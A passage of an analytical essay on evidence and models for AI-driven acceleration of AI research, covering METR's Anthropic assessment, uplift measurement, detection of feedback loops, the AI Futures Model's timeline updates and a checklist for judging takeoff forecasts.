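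Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, draws a stronger conclusion. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The blog Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, sums up his case in four points:

- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.
- Each gain in capability speeds up research less than the previous one.
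- Faster progress needs exponentially more compute and money.
- The measured rate of progress had not yet risen when he wrote, in September.

Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed had needed human intervention. In October, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* added that running more agents in parallel helps mainly with speed. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents soon stop helping with harder problems, though he notes that the data are limited.

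A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. Let s be the strength of the loop, so that a 1% improvement in software leads, through better AI researchers, to a further improvement of s × 1%. If s is below 1 and stays constant, while hiring and other outside inputs keep growing as before, the pace eventually settles at

1 / (1 − s)

times what it would be without the loop. Naam's estimate implies an s of 0.1 to 0.2 and a speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.25. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, in which one ECI point adds 9% to research effort when 15% is needed, implies an s of about 0.6 and an eventual speed-up of 2.5. A doubled pace therefore requires an s of only 0.5, so it would not show that the loop can sustain itself.

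One reply to Naam is that effects lag behind automation. Because leading models take months to train, work that Claude led in August could hardly improve a model released in September. If Claude's share rose evenly from 1% to 26%, it averaged about 13.5% over those six months. By the same arithmetic, this would make progress only 1.16 times as fast.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the effect has barely begun. According to Noahpinion, he points out that models went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in mathematics in 2026. He expects something similar in AI research, because it also takes a lot of persistence to collect many easy gains there. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting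 harder to find.

### METR's readings from inside Anthropic

METR published newer evidence on 5 November in its assessment of Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

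*AI R&D Is Accelerating* estimates that Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did over a baseline period starting in March 2024. That baseline already includes the faster growth after Epoch's bend, so the 1.9 measures a second acceleration. From public models alone, one could argue that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos and that the pace otherwise didn't change. Adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes the single step much less plausible.

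The size of the acceleration is still very uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods. It fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

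METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with the September system card, which reports a check for a sustained doubling due to AI. If 1.7 is a settled value, s is about 0.4, at least twice what Naam's estimate implies but still well below 1. If the effect is still building up, s is higher.

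Anthropic's safety commitments depend partly on whether AI has doubled the speed of research, and the evidence is too imprecise to settle this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version understated the acceleration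 overall.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions of METR's evidence, saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

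Several forecasters changed their views quickly. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. thezvi thinks forecasters are right to move their AI forecasts earlier, but worries that some are overreacting and wonders why the exact points on one company's graph should matter so much to them.

METR's findings weaken Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration, at least for Anthropic and for tasks that are easy to check. They don't refute his main claim, that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

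### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers can use randomised trials to measure uplift on work much smaller than a company's whole research programme. They randomly choose which tasks a developer may use AI for, then compare the times. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools in that trial are now old, but the result shows that people can badly misjudge their own uplift.

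Surveys depend on that judgment. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was a fourfold gain in output with Mythos Preview. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In its review of an earlier company risk report, METR (2026) gave a staff survey little weight because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. According to Infobae, METR also considered the informal polls of October 2026, which had an average of 12, very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers.

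Even an accurate report of how much AI speeds up one person's work wouldn't give the speed-up of a whole company. Suppose 40% of the time a project takes is work that AI can speed up, and the rest is waiting for experiments. If AI makes that work four times as fast, the whole project goes 1.43 times as fast. If AI makes it 12 times as fast, the project goes 1.58 times as fast. Tripling the reported speed-up therefore makes the project only about 10% faster.

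The amount of code is easy to count but exaggerates uplift more. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the supervising engineer thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. The company would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on that job, so it didn't gain four years of progress.

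Tests of AI working alone give very different results depending on how much room for improvement is left. Anthropic has each new model speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

METR's NanoGPT experiment started from the 78th of 82 recorded improvements, when people had already found most of the savings. The best agent gained about 1.5%. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR calculated that the six models it tested were better value than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. People had put roughly $250,000 worth of effort into the project.

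Leading AI companies have already heavily optimised their main systems, so the NanoGPT result may better indicate how much AI can improve them without human help. But METR tested none of the newest models, and it measured agents working alone, while researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR thinks a controlled comparison of the same researchers with and without AI would be much more informative, though it is hard to organise.

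### How soon an observer could detect acceleration

Li and colleagues calculated how long even an ideal observer would need to recognise a feedback loop. Their observer records the exact time of every improvement and has to decide between two explanations. In the first, improvements arrive at a constant average rate, so progress is exponential. In the second, each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by a fixed amount L. To keep the chance of error under either explanation at a chosen level, the observer needs about

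n = (12z²)^(1/3) / L^(2/3)

improvements, where z is 1.645 for an error of 5%. The power of 2/3 reflects how the evidence accumulates. After k improvements the log rate has risen by kL, and the next waiting time adds evidence roughly in proportion to (kL)². Over n improvements the total grows as L²n³, so multiplying L by eight cuts the required number to a quarter.

With Chan and colleagues' central values, λ − β is 0.39. If each improvement doubles software quality, L is 0.39 × ln 2, or 0.27, and the formula gives 7.6, so the observer needs eight doublings. By then, between 11% and 12% of the expected time until infinity remains.

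The formula is exact only as L approaches zero. In the exact calculation by Li and colleagues, the chance of error is still 6.4% after eight doublings, so the observer needs nine, which leaves 8.8% of the expected time. The table gives their exact results for improvements of several sizes, all with a starting pace equivalent to one doubling in 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected months until the decision | Expected months left | Share of expected time left |
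|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 8.8% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 1.1% |

An observer can recognise acceleration with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small steps, but only almost at the end if it comes in large ones. Nobody knows which case applies, because the size of an "improvement" in the model has no direct counterpart in real data.

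These assumptions make the observer's task easier. She knows the original rate and the exact value of L, the acceleration starts when her record does, and she decides only once. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that she would need about 1.6 times as many improvements if she didn't know the original rate. If L could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements would be enough. Checking after every improvement would require a stricter test, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

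At one doubling every 4.5 months, software would have doubled nearly three times in the year to October 2026, and at twice that pace about five times. The first three rows of the table require about 1.9, 4.1 and 9 doublings. An ideal observer could therefore already have determined whether there is feedback if progress came in 1% steps, but not if it came in doublings. Real observers see only a few model releases a year, so the lack of a clear verdict is only weak evidence against feedback. METR's estimate of 1.9 compares the pace of two periods, which is easier than testing for feedback, and doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

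In the same model, late detection could leave a government too little time to respond. Suppose improvements come in doublings and the government needs a year to prepare. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, it must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The worked example begins at 4.5 months, so even a government that started preparing immediately would have less than a 95% chance.

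Li and colleagues' limit applies only to an observer with no data beyond the arrival times. Data on compute, staff and uplift could reveal the cause of a speed-up before the arrival times do. Repeating METR's assessment would also help. If s stays near 0.4 and compute and staff grow as before, the ratio should stay at about 1.9 in later assessments. If s is rising towards 1, the ratio should keep climbing even if compute and staff don't grow faster.

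## Combining trend and model in one forecast

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, released the AI Futures Model to replace the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The new model extrapolates a trend to date its first milestone and uses a feedback model for later progress, so readers can see what each method contributes to a forecast.

### The stages of the AI Futures Model

The first milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A forecaster estimates when it will arrive by guessing what time horizon such an AI would need and extending METR's trend to that point. The model measures the remaining distance in effective compute rather than months, so the date changes if compute grows more slowly or AI speeds up research, but the effective compute required stays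 the same.

AI already speeds up research during this first stage. The share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People and AI together write the code for experiments, but extra coders add less and less, partly because experiments also need chips. The rest of the loop is

research effort = research taste × experiments completed

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

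effective compute = S × training compute

where S is software efficiency and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

The second stage runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researchers in taste, so the company no longer needs human researchers. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence, passing through "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as they exceed the typical professional.

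Once AI does all the coding, the supply of chips limits the number of experiments, so further acceleration depends mainly on taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. With compute fixed, m/β takes the place of r. Lifland's central values were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, a ratio of 0.79, so each doubling of research speed would take about 1.2 times as long as the last. The doublings got shorter in 38% of his simulations.

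Takeoff can still be fairly fast with a ratio below 1, because compute keeps growing in this model. In 43% of Lifland's simulations, superintelligence arrived within three years of the automated coder. He raised that to 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and doubling time | METR's data, with a judgement about which period to use |
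| Growth of compute and research staff | Past growth, with a judgement about when it slows |
| Speed at which AI's research taste improves | How fast AI passed through the human range on other tasks |
| Time horizon an automated coder needs | Judgement |
| Whether each horizon doubling is easier or harder than the last | Judgement |
| How far a shortage of chips holds up experiments | Judgement |

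### How one parameter moves the date

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. Changing just one of them, called q below, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. q is the ratio of the growth in effective compute needed for one doubling of the time horizon to the growth needed for the previous doubling. The horizon grows exponentially in effective compute if q is 1 and superexponentially if q is less than 1.

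With Kokotajlo's December settings, the forecast put the automated coder in 2029. Changing only q, to 1, moved the date to 2034. If he also shortened the current doubling time to about four months, to match the trend since 2024, the date moved back to 2030.

How much the required horizon matters also depends on q. Forecasters using the model have set that horizon anywhere from one year to 125 years of human work, all at 80% success. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour today, the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows steadily.

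| Horizon needed | Months if q = 1 | Months if q = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 work year | 44 | 30 |
| 3 work years | 50 | 32 |
| 125 work years | 72 | 39 |

When q is 0.92, varying the guess about the requirement across its whole range makes a difference of nine months, compared with 28 months when q is 1. The full model produces larger gaps than this table because it assumes that compute and staff will grow more slowly in later years, so any doublings left for the 2030s take longer.

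The same slowdown affects both the timeline and the takeoff speed. In one test, the time from automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years with q at 0.90 to more than four years with q at 1. Most of this increase seems to come from the automated coder arriving later. Setting q to 0.99 puts the automated coder at the beginning of 2040 and superintelligence about four years later. Lengthening today's doubling time to 9.5 months instead, without changing q, gives almost the same two dates.

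Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine q, so he built an alternative model that has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks and people remain the bottleneck on the rest, research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. He put f at 25–50% in January 2026, which implies a factor of 1.33 to 2. After that, f follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute.

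Under Kwa's parameter ranges, going from automating 50% of tasks to 99% takes between a thousandfold and a 240-millionfold increase in effective compute. At his starting growth rates, fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. His simulations, which let those rates change, give a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. His assumptions are deliberately conservative, since AI never does quite all of the research and the model doesn't use time horizons. But Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, and he doubts that anyone can test the model on older data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. He also leaves out superhuman research taste, so the model gives a timeline to 99% automation but no takeoff speed after that.

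### How the forecasts changed in 2026

Since December the group has updated its forecasts three times. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because of METR's new task suite and newly tested models, both lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change in the forecasts therefore came partly from new data on the trend and partly from a new judgement about what the trend means.

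*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, one from AI company revenue and one from coding uplift. It combined the three methods as a weighted mixture, with the most weight on uplift. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the *extra* speed from AI (uplift minus 1) has a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

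These guesses affect the date less than q does. If current uplift is only 1.2, the date is a year later, May 2029. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys imply after a correction for one unusually strong model, the date is November 2027.

The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and each method feeds into the same model of compute and research. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its forecasters may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

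The August medians were only slightly earlier than April's, but the group also changed the takeoff model so that companies have to train a new AI system before they benefit from better algorithms. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead made further adjustments by hand. He thought the model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident, and lowered it to 60%. He also gave a 25% chance that some unmodelled delay would make takeoff last at least six months, and capped the length of many runs to allow for the automation of chip production.

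The August update also specified that the forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. Earlier updates had been unclear about this. Someone who expects a long pause or strict regulation would therefore expect later dates, even if they agree with every number in the model.

#### The November update

METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a much larger revision. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that METR's estimates imply. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. He had also put a 50% chance on the superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of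 top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They still assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

They reached these figures partly with simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste predicts the superhuman AI researcher by July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift predicts it by mid-2028. They also filtered the existing model by running it many times and keeping only the runs that match the new evidence. The runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 have a median date of February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because most runs that reach 1.7 by November were climbing faster than that.

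Filtering combines data and model, but a strict filter treats a rough estimate as exact. For example, if METR had a 50% chance of reporting a figure like this when the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance when it was lower, the probability of so large a speed-up would rise only from 4% to 17%. Even this calculation relies too heavily on the 4%, because the surprising figure is itself evidence that the model was wrong. The forecasters looked for the error but reached no strong conclusions, so the runs that passed the filter may contain it too.

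In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to inferring superintelligence from faster AI research. People who expect a slow takeoff often argue that AI will lack the data to learn work outside AI research, and METR's findings are not evidence for or against that claim. Tadepalli also thinks compute for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and Naam's figures for real research tasks at OpenAI also point to slower progress.

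Tadepalli's first objection seems the strongest. The November evidence is a good reason to expect AI to automate AI research sooner, but a much weaker reason to shorten the estimated time from then until AI outperforms experts in every field.

### Slower forecasts and different definitions

Many AI researchers have given much later dates. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better than people, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation.

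The two milestones sound alike, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from wording. The answers also depended heavily on whether respondents estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year or the year matching a given probability.

Comparing the survey's 2047 with Kokotajlo's mid-2028 for an automated coder would therefore be misleading, since an automated coder only has to replace programmers. His closest match to the survey's milestone is top-expert-dominating AI. A reader of the forum version of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was less than two and a half years away, so early 2029 at the latest. By his estimates, the difference in milestones explains less than a year of the roughly 19-year gap. The word "every" in the survey's milestone might add some years, since a single task that is hard to automate would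 delay it.

The researchers answered in 2023, and some would probably give earlier dates now that they have seen the progress since then. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve and how easily its skills will spread from research to other work. A researcher who expects that spread to take decades could accept a forecast of an automated coder in 2028 and still give 2047 for machines that do every task better than people, in which case the difference in milestones would explain nearly the whole gap.

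### Weighting the trend and the feedback model

The trend should get most of the weight while its inputs keep growing at their old rates and people still do most of the research. Estimating AI's share of current progress is one way to judge how long that will last. If AI makes progress u times as fast, its share is (u − 1)/u. In December 2025, Lifland's median speed-up for software research was 1.1, which gives a share of 9%. At 1.7 the share is 41%, and the old trend describes only the remaining 59%. As the share rises, forecasts more than a year or so ahead should depend more on the feedback model, though the share isn't a formula for the weights.

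A forecast that combines the methods has to avoid counting AI's speed-up twice. Suppose horizons are growing by 2.8 doublings a year and AI already makes that growth 1.7 times as fast. Without AI, growth would be 1.65 doublings a year. If AI's speed-up later reaches 3, the forecast should be 1.65 × 3, or 4.9 doublings a year. Multiplying the measured trend by 3 would wrongly give 8.4. The AI Futures Project fixed a related error in August. Its code had assumed that AI was not yet speeding up progress, so it predicted the automated coder too early.

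A forecaster should run the feedback model with a range of values for r, a substantial part of it below 1, because published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The runs should also include cases in which experiments, data or training time slow the automated researchers. Using only the central value of r produces an acceleration in every run or a slowdown in every run, which makes the result look much more certain than it is.

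New data should change the weights. Before each new measurement, the forecaster writes down the probability of each possible result under each method. Afterwards she multiplies each method's weight by the probability of the actual result under that method, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. If the trend and the model start at 50% each, and the result had a probability of 10% under the trend and 30% under the model, the weights become 25% and 75%. The probabilities have to allow for measurement error, because a single measurement as uncertain as METR's current estimates shouldn't move the weights far.

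#### An illustrative example with two scenarios

The numbers in this example are invented. Takeoff starts when AI can do all AI research and ends when software efficiency has doubled eight times, which the forecaster thinks is enough for AI to outperform experts at all cognitive work. In both scenarios, the first doubling takes three months.

| Scenario | Probability | Each doubling, relative to the last | Length of takeoff |
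|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback wins | 40% | 0.8 times as long | 12 months |
| Bottlenecks win | 60% | 1.2 times as long | 50 months |

The average is 35 months, but neither scenario is close to that. A government that prepared for a 35-month takeoff would be almost two years late in the first scenario and might rush measures it had time to test in the second. The forecaster should report both scenarios with their probabilities, alongside any average.

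She can also work out when she will know more. After nine months, software has doubled four times in the first scenario and twice in the second. Suppose her measurements then suggest four doublings, a result with a probability of 60% in the first scenario and 10% in the second. The odds of the first scenario rise from 4:6 to 4:1, which raises its probability from 40% to 80%. But if the first scenario is true, the takeoff then has only about three and a half months left. Any measure that takes longer than that to prepare has to start earlier, while she still gives the first scenario a probability of 40%.

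### Questions to ask about a takeoff forecast

1. What are the start and end points, and how would an outsider know that AI had reached them? "From AGI to superintelligence" is too vague unless the forecaster defines both.
2. What does the forecast assume about regulation, pauses and the supply of chips?
3. Which measurements does the trend use, over what period and on what scale? Would another reasonable period change the answer by months or by years?
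4. What grew while the trend held, and can it keep growing at that rate until the forecast date?
5. Which numbers did the forecaster guess? Ask to see the result with the most influential guess moved to each end of its plausible range.
6. How likely does the forecaster think it is that r is below 1, and what happens in those cases?
7. Where do the automated researchers get chips for experiments, data for work that is hard to score, and time to train new models?
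8. If the forecast covers all cognitive work, what is the evidence that progress in AI research will carry over to other fields?
9. What did the same method predict a year ago, and did the forecaster choose the measure before seeing the results?
10. Does the median describe a likely outcome, or does it fall between two groups of outcomes?
11. What result in the next six months would change the forecast, and by how much?
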